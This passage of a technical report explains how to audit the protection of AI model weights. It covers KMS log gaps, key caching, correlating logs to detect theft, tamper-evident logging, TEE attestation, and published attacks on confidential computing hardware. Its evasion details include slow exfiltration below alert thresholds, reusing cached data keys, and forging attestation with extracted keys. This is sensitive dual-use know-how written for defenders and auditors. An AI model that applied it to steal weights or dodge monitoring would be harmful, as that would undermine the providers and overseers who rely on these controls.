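Because the labels have to match, they can't record the reason for a particular request. The test program in the archived-key example attached request number 118 when it unwrapped the key. With AWS's context field, that would fail unless the same number had been attached when the key was wrapped. On AWS, the provider can instead put the request number in the name of the temporary login session, which appears under userIdentity.

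A key owner's log can omit refused requests. AWS logs failed calls only "in some scenarios", and when it denies a request from another company's account, it records the denial in that account's log, not the key owner's. If an outsider tries to use the provider's key from their own AWS account and is refused, the provider's log will not show the attempt.

The auditor should also confirm that the log exists. AWS records KMS calls by default, but Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classifies encryption and decryption as data reads, and the cloud-management company Cloudaware notes that Google's data access logs are off by default because they can grow large. An administrator who turns on these logs can still exempt specific users.

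### What the AI Controls Matrix asks for

Under LOG-12, the Cloud Security Alliance expects timestamped records of each key's creation, use, rotation and destruction, with metadata that links each use to a model or dataset. The log has to cover developers, data scientists and automated tools.

Every KMS records which identity used a key and when, but the purpose is harder to record. The checks require a stated purpose in special cases, such as opening an archived key, but not each time the serving system loads a model. Requiring one for every load would be pointless, because a program would write the same words every time.

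CEK-11 works better for everyday use because it requires the provider to be able to detect the use of a key outside its assigned purpose. An AWS log entry has no purpose field, so the provider has to compare the caller and the context with the key inventory. If the inventory lists the key's purpose as loading production models, an unwrap by the fine-tuning system is outside that purpose, whatever the reason.

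CEK-21 and LOG-05 require the provider to correlate these records with other security logs. LOG-07 puts access to model weights, including failed attempts, in the scope of logging, and LOG-09 adds model loading and version switching. Correlation is probably the most important of the framework's logging requirements, because the KMS log has a large gap.

### One entry, any number of decryptions

The KMS controls a data key's release but not its later use. If a checkpoint has a single data key, one log entry can therefore cover all 500 billion weights. The entry looks the same whether the machine loaded the model once, decrypted the file ten times or sent the key to somebody else.

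Some software is designed to reuse data keys without contacting the KMS each time, which widens the gap. AWS's *Data key caching* (2026) describes a programming library that can keep data keys in memory and look there first. If it finds a matching key, it uses that key and the KMS log gets no new entry. AWS leaves the feature off by default and tells developers to use it cautiously.

Developers cache data keys because KMS requests take time and cost money. NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime, had been making millions of duplicate requests an hour. AWS's *Caching KMS data keys in multi-thread environments* describes how the company cut its KMS costs by 77% by keeping data keys in memory and refreshing them, by default, every hour. OpenAI makes the same compromise by rechecking customers' keys hourly.

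The auditor can ask for the cache settings. AWS's post introducing the feature lists limits on a cached key's age and on the number of messages and bytes it encrypts. Only the age limit does much to protect a checkpoint, because the other two count only encryption, and a thief wants to decrypt. Even the age limit restricts only the library, so an intruder who has copied the data key out of memory can use it for as long as the encrypted file exists.

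A similar gap appears when Amazon's storage service encrypts files with a setting called S3 Bucket Keys turned on. The service temporarily keeps one key for a whole bucket (a top-level storage folder) and derives the files' data keys from it. AWS's *Reducing the cost of SSE-KMS with Amazon S3 Bucket Keys* states that later requests that use this key do not reach the KMS and are not checked against the key policy. The log entries that do appear name the bucket instead of the file.

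AWS fetches a bucket key at least once for each requester, so that every requester appears in the log. But different people can count as one requester. AWS later changed the feature so that separate login sessions under the same role can share a bucket key. If six engineers debug the serving system under that system's role, one log entry may cover all six.

The setting can cut KMS request costs by up to 99%, and AWS aims it at workloads with millions or billions of files. A provider with a few hundred checkpoints saves almost nothing with it, so an auditor can reasonably ask for it to be off wherever weights are stored. For inference logs, the saving may be worth the loss of detail.

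### Two loads of the same weights

Storage logs fill part of the gap, if the provider has them. AWS's *Amazon S3 CloudTrail events* explains that CloudTrail doesn't log reads of individual files by default, and AWS's *Logging data events* adds that logging them costs extra. AWS's *WKLD.07* recommends paying for these logs for any bucket that holds sensitive data. A provider that has never changed the default can list every time a checkpoint's data key was unwrapped but not know whether anyone read the checkpoint.

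Analysts match entries in different logs by the details they share. AWS's *Amazon EC2 example one* matches a KMS entry with one from Amazon's computing service by their shared disk ID, user and account. For model weights, the equivalent details are the checkpoint's name, the role and the machine's address.

The next table shows the same machine loading version 3.2 twice over a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection. At that speed, a terabyte takes a little over 13 minutes to transfer. The checkpoint has a single data key to keep the example short.

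| Log | 3 November | 4 November |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment system | 09:58, machine 17 replaces a crashed one, ticket 2041 | Nothing |
| KMS | 10:00, serving role unwraps the data key | Nothing |
| Storage | 10:00 to 10:14, machine 17 reads 1 TB | 02:10 to 02:24, machine 17 reads 1 TB |
| Model loading | 10:16, version 3.2 ready on machine 17 | Nothing |
| Outgoing traffic | 3 GB in the next hour, to users | 02:12 to 02:26, 1 TB to an unfamiliar address |

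The first load is ordinary. In the second, an intruder who controls machine 17 has kept the data key the machine received the previous morning, so the KMS log shows nothing unusual. The storage entry alone would not prove theft, because machines also reread checkpoints after a crash. The evidence of theft is a full read with no deployment before it and no loaded model after it, followed by an outgoing transfer of the same size. The transfer could still be innocent, such as a copy to a new backup site, but then the destination address would belong to the company and someone would have filed a ticket.

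If the intruder had asked the KMS for the data key again, the new log entry would have had the same role, machine, key and context as the legitimate one. Only the time, the request's serial numbers and perhaps the session name would have differed.

An intruder can leave even less evidence by copying the weights from the memory of machine 17, which already holds them. This causes no storage read, so only the network log can record the theft. The intruder can make that record harder to notice by sending ten gigabytes a day for 100 days, well below the 72 gigabytes of answers that the machine sends to users every day. Network monitoring therefore has to add up the traffic to each destination over months.

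This matching depends on the systems' clocks agreeing. If the storage system's clock were ten minutes slow, the legitimate read would seem to start at 09:50, before anybody had approved the deployment. LOG-06 requires a common time source and a limit on drift, which the provider sets. An auditor can measure the drift by comparing the times recorded for one known event in each log.

### Sampling and searching the whole log

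The earlier figures for a sample of 25 requests follow from a general formula. If a share *p* of the events is improper, a random sample of *n* contains at least one improper event with probability

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

The table shows how little a larger sample helps when improper events are rare.

| Improper events | 25 sampled | 300 sampled | 3,000 sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 93% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
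| 1 in 100 | 22% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.5% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0025% | 0.03% | 0.3% |

If each checkpoint has 250 data keys, as in the earlier example of chunked storage, a provider needs only 4,000 loads a year, or about 11 a day, to reach a million unwraps. The auditor would have to examine 950,000 of them to have a 95% chance of finding a single improper one. A thief who unwrapped all 250 data keys would leave 250 improper entries, and a sample of 25 would still miss all of them more than 99% of the time.

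Auditors don't need to sample, though, because a computer can read every entry. An entry in the format AWS prints takes up less than two kilobytes, so a million entries take up less than two gigabytes. AWS describes how a customer, Simon Data, could query its CloudTrail logs for every stored file that had recently triggered a decryption. Simon Data wanted to save money, but an auditor can use the same kind of query to find every unwrap by an account that isn't on the approved list.

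Sampling is still useful for checks that require human judgement. A query can confirm that all 4,000 loads had a ticket, but the auditor has to read tickets to judge whether they made sense, and 25 is a reasonable number to start with.

### Rules that raise an alarm, and how to test them

A yearly search finds a theft months after the weights have gone, so the provider needs rules that run all the time. Thalassa Cloud's *KMS audit logging*, the documentation of a small cloud company, suggests alerts for unusual volumes of decryption, for callers outside the expected accounts, for repeated failures and for any export of a key. A provider could add some that join several logs:

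- an unwrap by the serving system with no deployment or crash in the previous 15 minutes
- a read of most of a checkpoint with no loaded model half an hour later
- more than 50 gigabytes to one unfamiliar address within 90 days

In the timeline above, the first of these would have missed the theft, because there was no unwrap. The second would have raised an alert at about 02:54, almost half an hour after the transfer ended. The third would have triggered within a minute of the transfer's start. That would still leave an engineer only 13 minutes to wake up, log in and understand the problem, so it would be wiser to let the rule cut the connection automatically.

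Vague alert rules tend to hide a theft among false alarms. If a rule for "unusual" unwraps wrongly flags one legitimate event in a thousand, a million events a year produce 1,000 false alarms, nearly three a day, and staff soon learn to close them unread. A rule that flags any caller not on a short permitted list causes far fewer false alarms, but it can't catch an intruder who uses the serving system's own login. The provider needs both kinds of rule and has to prune the vague ones regularly.

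LOG-12 requires alerts on suspicious key operations but doesn't describe how to test them. Auditors can use the method described in CCC-07, a control on unexpected changes to models. In that test, the auditor creates artificial deviations and checks that the alerts appear on time, have the right severity and reach the right people.

1. The auditor and one senior manager agree on a time. The staff on call don't know about it.
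2. The release pipeline encrypts a terabyte of random numbers under the weights key, and labels it like an ordinary checkpoint.
3. At 03:00 on a Sunday, a serving machine unwraps the data key and reads the file, with no deployment to explain it.
4. The machine starts sending the file to an outside address that the auditor controls.
5. The auditor notes when each alert appeared, who received it and what that person did.

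The ordinary label in step 2 matters because monitoring teams often exclude anything marked as a test. The request in step 3 should succeed because the test is meant to show what happens after the permissions have failed, and a refused request would test the permissions instead. If the alert appears at 03:04 and nobody opens it until 09:00, the alert rule works but the response is too slow.

One success is weak evidence that the rule is reliable. If the provider detects all of *n* planted events, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For ten events that bound is 26%, and lowering it to 5% takes 59 events. These figures apply only to thefts that resemble the planted ones, so the auditor learns more from ten varied events than from 59 copies of one scenario.

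Rules that look for bad entries don't raise an alert when entries stop arriving. LOG-14 requires immediate notice to the accountable person when monitoring itself fails. The auditor can test this by having somebody cut the log feed from an unimportant account and waiting for the notice, which could take a long time at some companies.

### Protecting the log from the people it records

A key officer who misuses a key has a reason to edit the log, and so does an intruder with the officer's login. The Cloud Security Alliance calls for audit records to be kept separate from operational data, with duties divided so that people can't alter or delete the evidence. Logs are usually kept in a separate cloud account that has write-once storage and administrators with no permissions on the keys. Nobody, including an administrator, can change or delete records in write-once storage until a set date.

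The provider can also make tampering visible. AWS's *Validating CloudTrail log file integrity* explains a method that uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. CloudTrail computes a hash of every log file. Each hour it writes a digest file with the hashes *h*₁ to *h*ₙ of that hour's log files and the previous digest's signature *s*ₜ₋₁, and signs the whole:

*s*ₜ = Sign(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, *s*ₜ₋₁)

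If an intruder deletes one line from the 02:00 log file, the file's hash changes and no longer matches the one in the digest. If the intruder also corrects the digest, its signature becomes invalid, and only Amazon has the private key needed to sign it again. Deleting the digest is also detectable, because the 03:00 digest contains the missing digest's signature. The chain can also support a claim that CloudTrail delivered no log files during a given period.

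The digest chain can show that a log was deleted, but it can't restore the log. The digests are stored in the same bucket as the logs, so someone with permission to empty that bucket could destroy both. The write-once storage is therefore still necessary.

After the feature is switched on, someone still has to run the validation. The auditor should ask who runs it and how often, or run it during the audit. AWS supplies a command that starts with the newest digest and works backwards. The command checks files only where CloudTrail originally delivered them, so a provider that later moves its logs to a safer account has to write its own checking tool. Having CloudTrail deliver the logs to that account from the start is simpler.

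Someone can bypass all these protections by stopping the entries from being written. Because there can be so many KMS events, AWS lets an administrator exclude them from a trail, its term for a stored log feed. The exclusion covers every KMS event, and nobody can recover what the trail misses while the exclusion is in effect. The change itself is logged as PutEventSelectors, so an auditor should search the year's log for that name before drawing any conclusion from the rest.

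LOG-04 also requires a record of who reads the logs. A provider that encrypts its CloudTrail files under its own KMS key gets this record automatically. AWS's *How Amazon CloudTrail uses Amazon KMS* shows that opening a log file produces a new Decrypt entry with the reader's role and the name of the file. Such entries may expose an intruder who reads the logs to check whether anyone has noticed the intrusion.

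The framework sets no minimum retention period and refers instead to the provider's own policies for the model's lifecycle. A sensible minimum for logs covering weights is as long as the weights remain unpublished and worth stealing, because a stolen model may surface long after the theft. If it surfaces after 14 months and the provider keeps logs for 12, the logs from the time of the theft will already have been deleted. The KMS log takes up only two gigabytes per million entries, so storage costs don't justify deleting it early, though full storage and network logs can be much larger.

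### What can happen behind a clean log

If the auditor has searched the KMS log for the whole year, the chain of digests is intact, and the planted events all set off alerts, the log supports the fairly narrow conclusion that no unapproved account successfully used these keys through this KMS during the year.

The weights could have been stolen even if the key management service (KMS) log shows no unauthorised key use. A thief may have copied a data key in the previous year, or used the serving system's login so that their requests looked like the system's own. Someone could have restored a backup of the wrapping key to a hardware security module outside the company's logging. Or the thief may have needed no key, because they found an unencrypted checkpoint or read the weights from a machine's memory. Storage, network and model-loading logs cover some of these cases, but an auditor cannot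 conclude that there was "no unauthorised access to model weights" from the KMS log alone.

If a company with hundreds of engineers has a log that shows no refused requests for a year, the log probably omits failures. At a company that size, somebody will mistype a key's name or run an old script every week or so.

### Users' data in the log

The labels that make a log useful can also expose personal information. AWS records these labels, called the encryption context, in readable form in the log. It warns customers to keep sensitive information out of them, but also suggests using part of a file's path as a label. This is harmless for a checkpoint, but the path to a batch of inference logs might contain a customer's name or a user's email address. Everyone who can read the security log would then see whose conversations someone opened, and when.

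Putting a user's email address in the label on a wrapped data key is a mistake that is hard to undo. The label is bound to the wrapped key, so changing it means wrapping the key again, and the old log entries stay in write-once storage until their retention period ends. A provider could destroy the key to a user's conversations on request and still have the user's email address in its security log for years. Random identifiers avoid the problem if the table linking them to customers is in a separate system with fewer readers and the provider can delete rows from it.

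Under one LOG-09 check, by contrast, log records should include inference inputs and summaries of outputs "where feasible". A provider that followed this literally would copy users' prompts into logs that the security team keeps for years, without the protection of the originals' encryption key. An auditor should accept a reference to the encrypted prompt instead. LOG-08 calls for technical measures that let customers detect sensitive data in logs and remove it or replace it with tokens, but its checks apply to customers who opt in, so the provider still has to choose safe labels for everyone else.

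## Releasing keys only to verified hardware, and laboratory attacks on that hardware

A provider can make a stolen serving login much less useful by having the KMS check the machine as well as the login. The KMS then releases the data key only to a processor that proves it is running approved code in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware isolation used in confidential computing. Since 2025, university researchers have broken several types of TEE, some with less than $1,000 of equipment.

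### From power-on to decrypted weights

Suppose machine 17 has to load version 3.2 of Model A. The steps below combine the descriptions of attestation for processors in *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) and for accelerators in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

1. The processor starts the serving software in a confidential virtual machine and encrypts its memory with a key that the host's operating system never receives. Intel's version of this technology is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. The accelerator starts in a protected mode of its own.
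2. The hardware measures the software by computing a hash of what it loads.
3. The key-release service sends a random number, the challenge, which it will accept only once.
4. The virtual machine creates a temporary key pair. The processor puts the hash, the challenge and the temporary public key into a report and signs it with its attestation key, which nobody outside the chip should be able to use. The accelerator signs a separate report.
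5. A verifier traces both signatures to the chip makers' certificates and compares the hash with a list of approved values.
6. The KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it with the temporary public key, so that only this virtual machine can read it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint in protected memory and sends the weights to the accelerator over an encrypted link.

The verifier's decision in step 5 comes down to three tests. For a report *r* with signature *s*, the KMS releases the data key only if

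Verify(*pk*, *r*, *s*) = true,  *m* ∈ *A*  and  *n* = *n*₀

Here *pk* is the chip's public attestation key, *m* is the hash in the report, *A* is the approved list, *n* is the challenge in the report and *n*₀ is the challenge the service sent.

These tests would block most of the 34 routes to the weights in the earlier example. The two engineers who can log in as the serving system couldn't unwrap a data key from their laptops. The 30 developers who can deploy code without review could still deploy it, but the new code would have a new hash, and the KMS wouldn't unwrap a data key for it until somebody approved that hash.

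Bugs in the approved software remain a problem. An intruder who exploits a flaw in the serving program gets inside the protected area, and the hash won't reveal the break-in because it was computed beforehand. A program with an approved function for exporting weights will also pass every test.

### What an auditor can check

The auditor can verify the signatures without relying on the provider, because the certificates come from the chip makers. Checking the approved list takes more work, because a hash alone doesn't show which software it came from. Ideally the provider's builds are reproducible, meaning that the same source code always produces the same file. The auditor can then rebuild the serving software, compute its hash and look for it on the list.

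Software versions with serious flaws also need to be removed from the list. If version 8 of the serving software has such a flaw and its hash is still approved, an intruder can start version 8, obtain the data key and exploit the flaw.

Anyone who can add a hash to the approved list without a second person's approval can write a program that copies the weights, add its hash and receive the data key. The two-officer rule for changes to a key's policy should therefore also cover changes to the list. Auditors should treat a list that any release engineer can edit as the weak point, even if key permissions are strict.

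After confirming that a legitimate request succeeds, the auditor can try several that should fail.

| Request | Reason to refuse it |
|---|---|
| Approved software with one line changed | Its hash isn't on the list |
| Approved software in an ordinary virtual machine | The hardware hasn't signed a report |
| Approved software in debug mode | The host may be able to read the memory |
| Yesterday's valid report | The service has already used that challenge |
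| A withdrawn version | Its hash is no longer on the list |
| Approved software on a genuine chip that the provider doesn't own | The chip isn't on the provider's list of machines |

Many providers will probably fail the last test, because ordinary attestation proves that a chip is genuine without proving whose it is.

Attestation can also omit important software. On NVIDIA's Blackwell B300 systems, several customers can share the switches that connect the accelerators. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a customer can verify the processor's evidence and the accelerator's mode, but not the host program that manages the switches, its configuration or the routing tables it sets. For a model spread over eight accelerators, the auditor should ask who administers that program.

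### What protection costs in speed

Jain and colleagues say confidential computing usually adds a delay of 10–20%, and give this as a reason most model serving runs without it. Two sets of measurements from 2026 give a wider range. Asad and Grunseid used an Intel Xeon server with eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. For *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) rented a Google Cloud machine with one H100, an older accelerator.

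| Accelerators | Workload | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × B200 | Serving MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion weights) | 1.5% |
| 8 × B200 | Serving the same model | About 3% |
| 1 × B200 | Serving Qwen2.5-72B with patched software | Under 1% in most tests |
| 1 × B200 | Serving Qwen3-8B with software as shipped | 34–39% |
| 8 × B200 | Training models of about 40 billion weights | 10–13% |
| 1 × H100 | Serving Mistral-7B | 15% |
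| 1 × H100 | Serving Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for the two H100 tests, but they divide by the slower speed in confidential mode. The percentages in the table are relative to the normal speed so that the rows are comparable. Users also waited 22% and 28% longer for the first token of an answer.

Most of the loss in badly configured systems comes from sending the accelerator too many small instructions. Each one travels over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, the serving software sent about 185 instructions for every step of generating text, which predicts a delay of

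185 × 12 μs ≈ 2.2 ms

The measured delay was 2.28 ms on a step that normally took 4.51 ms, which cut throughput by a third. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. Systems with several accelerators also lose throughput because the accelerators encrypt the data they send one another. On eight B200s, this loss rose to about 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in a low figure. But their method is sound. They compared the same machine, disks and model with protection on and off, and they published the bad results along with the good ones. Their 1–3% is best read as what a skilled team can achieve. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity on an H100, which seems a safer margin for a provider that hasn't tuned its software.

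Loading a model slows down far more than running it, but the added delay is small compared with the time needed to transfer the model over the network. In one test, copying data to a B200 ran at 3.5 gigabytes a second instead of 51.6. At those rates, a one-terabyte checkpoint split across eight accelerators would take about 36 seconds to copy instead of 2.4. In the earlier timeline, the network transfer took 13 minutes for the same checkpoint.

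### Systems in use

The best-known deployed systems use attestation to protect users' prompts, and the user's device verifies the servers. Apple has run Private Cloud Compute since 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. It publishes the measurements of its server software in a public log, and the phone encrypts a request only for servers whose measurement appears there. Google launched a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in 2025, and Meta has one for WhatsApp called Private Processing.

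Apple's public log lets outside researchers examine the software behind each measurement. A provider that uses attestation to protect its weights has less reason to publish its list of approved measurements, but it could show the list and the source code to an auditor.

In June 2025, Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, published a design for confidential inference that covers weights as well as prompts. They presented it as research, not as a description of a running service. An auditor can't treat a published design as evidence about a company's production machines. The auditor would need records of a year of key releases, each with the measurement that the verifier accepted.

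### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a provider's model on their own servers, where the provider does not control the host. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest (WCM), an open specification for this case. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, as saying that WCM "protects the model from the customer".

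The manifest is a file that accompanies the encrypted weights. It identifies the weights and lists the approved measurements and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The model's builder and the custodian, who runs the key-release service, both sign it. The service keeps its own record of which manifest applies, because otherwise a thief could present a different manifest with valid signatures from someone else.

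WCM also limits how long a key release lasts. The customer's machine must renew its authorisation at set intervals or stop serving the model and erase the key. This limit improves on ordinary envelope encryption, where a machine can keep a data key indefinitely. But it depends on the approved software obeying the rule, and Siddique concedes in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* that the sample code can't prove that a production machine has wiped its memory.

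His article describes a public demonstration with two requests. The first contained an approved measurement, and the service released a key. The second contained a modified measurement, and the service refused it because the measurement wasn't on the approved list. The evidence in both requests was fake and generated by ordinary software, and the demonstration used a placeholder key, with no model weights or protected hardware. The 91 tests that come with the specification also use fake certificates, and they omit the cryptographic check of the accelerator's report. The demonstration and tests show that the decision logic works as written, but they don't test whether a real chip would keep a real key secret.

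OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. Because this is the company's account of its own test, an auditor should repeat the second request on the customer's actual machine, with software that someone has really modified.

WCM needs a connection to the key-release service. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (Vandenberghe, Gunn and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative for devices that start up offline, which burns a secret into the chip's fuses and derives the model's key from it. The prototype ran small image-recognition models with about 6% more delay. But once the secret is in the chip, the provider can no longer refuse the key, and the design explicitly does not cover invasive physical attacks.

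### Attacks through the memory slots

Most current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who can watch the connection between processor and memory can therefore recognise repeated values and gradually work out secrets. Older Intel chips for personal computers avoided this weakness, but could protect only small amounts of memory. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) explain in *TEE.fail* that the weaker, deterministic method helped manufacturers raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

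All four of the following attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Published | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Up to about $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, from servers with older DDR4 memory |
| Battering RAM | September 2025 | Under €50 | Access to protected memory on Intel and AMD servers, also with DDR4 |
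| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine, with current DDR5 memory |
| DDRop | September 2026 | A "low-cost" board | Forged attestation on Intel TDX and interference with AMD virtual machines |

WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues also modified the server's operating system, so the attacker needs administrator control as well as physical access. They extracted the attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. In a test of Phala Network's dstack, a tool for running software in TDX, they then passed off an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran AI workloads with no protection. A key-release service should therefore check that the processor and accelerator attestations come from the same machine.

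Battering RAM redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can reach protected data. DDR5 makes this impractical, so in *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) used a board that drops some writes to memory without the processor detecting it. The processor then reads old data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, they used this to switch a protected virtual machine into debug mode. The board runs at full memory speed and takes minutes to install, but the attacker also needs control of the server (The Hacker News, *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing*, 2026).

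The chip makers don't dispute the 2025 results. Intel (2025) replied to WireTap and Battering RAM that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access, and that it wouldn't register a vulnerability. It said an integrity feature on newer Xeon processors gives some protection against Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel says no software update can change the encryption engine in existing processors, so auditors should expect the weakness to last as long as the servers do. De Meulemeester and colleagues disclosed DDRop in coordination with both companies.

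### Attacks that need no physical access

Confidential computing is supposed to protect against a hostile administrator of the host machine, so attacks that need only software are harder for vendors to dismiss. Researchers published three such attacks on AMD processors in 2026.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how to extract the secret seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys. Each firmware version has a different key, but a thief who has the seed can presumably compute the keys for later versions too, so a chip can appear fully updated after its owner has lost control of it. A provider can't fix this by installing the next update. It would be prudent to exclude Milan processors from the machines that may receive keys for valuable weights.

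XCA's *Mior* (2026) shows how a malicious host can misdirect traffic inside the processor while the processor is setting up its protections. The setup appears to succeed, but the protections aren't in place. The host can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory or forge its attestation reports. *SKYFALL* (November 2026) uses traces left in the processor's cache to recover data from protected virtual machines. AMD registered it as a vulnerability, CVE-2026-40671, a different response from the one it gave to the physical attacks.

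Attackers can also target the connection to the verified machine. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden led a study of attested TLS, which adds attestation to ordinary TLS connections. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can divert a connection to a compromised machine while the client's checks still indicate the legitimate one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing, among others.

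WCM encrypts the data key with a public key in the signed report. That should defeat simple forwarding, because a machine that passes on another machine's report can't read the reply. This encryption doesn't help if the compromised machine can produce an acceptable report itself.

### Why a stolen attestation key defeats the release decision

The verifier receives only the report *r* and its signature *s*, and accepts them because only a genuine chip should be able to produce that signature. A thief who has extracted an attestation key can forge and sign a report containing an approved hash, the current challenge and the thief's own public key, and this report passes all three tests. The KMS then encrypts the data key with the thief's public key, the thief decrypts it on an ordinary computer, and the log records a normal release to approved software.

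If the verifier accepts every chip that Intel has certified, a thief can buy a suitable server, extract its attestation key and use that key against a provider without access to its data centre. The thief still needs a login with permission to use the wrapping key, and a copy of the encrypted checkpoint. The provider added attestation to protect the checkpoint if someone stole both, but it doesn't stop a thief who also has the attestation key.

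A list of the provider's own chips largely removes this shortcut. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that runs the machines signs a certificate for each processor's unique ID, and the verifier checks that the ID in the attestation evidence has one. This works even against a forged report, because the chip maker's certificate ties each attestation key to the chip it came from. The check took about five milliseconds. AMD and Intel have their own schemes for showing who runs or owns a machine, but AMD's is mainly for cloud companies and Intel's works only with Intel chips.

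With the list in place, the thief has to get the key from one of the provider's machines. Sakurai does not consider attackers who can do that, including anyone who tampers with a server before delivery. The auditor should compare the list with the hardware inventory and check that the provider removes machines from the list when it sells them. For Intel machines, Sakurai suggests a factory reset on arrival, which discards platform secrets that somebody might have extracted earlier.

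### Weights in accelerator memory

Asad and Grunseid write that model weights remain encrypted in the accelerator's memory, but Jain and colleagues say the weights are readable there because decrypting them at every use would be far too slow. Jain and colleagues are more reliable on this point, since Asad and Grunseid measured speed and explicitly assumed the security guarantee.

An attacker could read the weights from another host on the same infrastructure, from another customer's accelerator on the same internal network, or through a device attached to the hardware. An attack called Hermes, an example of the last approach, reconstructed a complete model from traffic between processor and accelerator. Confidential computing encrypts that traffic, so Hermes shouldn't work against it. Reading the accelerator's memory directly remains possible in principle, but it is much harder than fitting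 a board into a memory slot, because the memory is in the same package as the accelerator's own processor.

Jain and colleagues' own defence, CloakLM, makes a stolen copy of the memory hard to interpret. It limits the bandwidth available for copying, and it shuffles the weights and scatters them over unrelated parts of memory, so a thief needs the serving software's map to put them back in order. They present CloakLM as a way to make theft harder and don't claim that it keeps the weights secret. Anyone who controls the host's operating system can read the map, so an auditor should not accept CloakLM as a substitute for encryption or for limits on host access. It could still slow down someone who copies the memory from outside.

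### Which attackers each argument concerns

In *AI Security Priorities*, more than 20 experts ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority in AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights as the eighth. Most of the apparent conflict between this ranking and the laboratory attacks disappears once we specify which attacker the hardware must stop.

The strongest argument for confidential computing is that it protects against people who never touch the machine. The hash test keeps a remote intruder with the serving login, an engineer who wants to run an unapproved program, and a developer who slips in new code from getting the keys. Attested release also gives a provider a technical way to enforce RAND's level 3 rule against staff reading the weights directly. The memory-slot attacks don't weaken this argument, provided the verifier accepts only the provider's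 own chips.

Protection against the host's administrators, including a cloud company's staff, is less certain. The technology is designed to keep them out, but Mior and SKYFALL show that on AMD machines they could sometimes get in. Firmware fixes protect against this only if the verifier rejects older versions, so the auditor should check the oldest version it still accepts.

Critics are right that someone who can open the server can defeat this hardware's protections, and the manufacturers agree. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped to build Battering RAM, names data-centre maintenance staff and government surveillance as plausible routes, and says the attack leaves no trace. But fitting the board under a memory module normally means switching the machine off. Even if the attack may leave no trace on the server, the provider can match unexplained restarts with the record of who entered the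 room, and withhold keys from a machine until somebody has inspected it. The price of the board is a poor guide to the danger, because an attacker with $1,000, the budget RAND assumes at its lowest level, would also need rare skills, control of the operating system and a way past the guards.

The customer in OPAQUE's scenario already has the last two, because a company or government that runs the provider's model in its own building owns the server, administers it and can open it at leisure. A list of approved chips doesn't help, because the customer's chips are on it. WCM still stops the customer's ordinary staff and outside hackers from copying the weights, and a contract may deter the customer itself. A provider shouldn't rely on either if the customer is a state with a strong interest in the model. Before sending weights to such a site, the provider should assume that the customer could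 extract them and decide whether it would still agree to the deal.

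## Whether the encryption algorithms still hold

Permissions, logs and attestation all rely on the assumption that nobody can decrypt a file without its key. Part of that assumption came into doubt on 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that tests of their unreleased models had exposed weaknesses in some widely used internet cryptography. Each company made its discoveries independently. Because the problem is mathematical, a software patch can't fix it, and providers have to replace the affected algorithms.

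### The December 2026 announcements

The US government had made the first announcement three days earlier, on 2 December, when the NSA (2026) told owners of national security systems to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography (public-key algorithms designed to resist quantum computers). It did so partly because AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries to the government. In a joint statement the same day, the White House's cyber office (ONCD), the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) said that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, whose clouds hold many model providers' keys, were among the eight companies that endorsed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

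Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI said only that NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to complete their own migrations several years from now, but they now aim for the first half of 2027, and sooner for critical systems. They know the details, and a hurried migration is expensive, so their schedule is probably better evidence of the danger than the reassuring wording.

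According to a report by the news site Axios, summarised in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026), the laboratories have not broken encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, encryption is at risk even if nobody builds a quantum computer.

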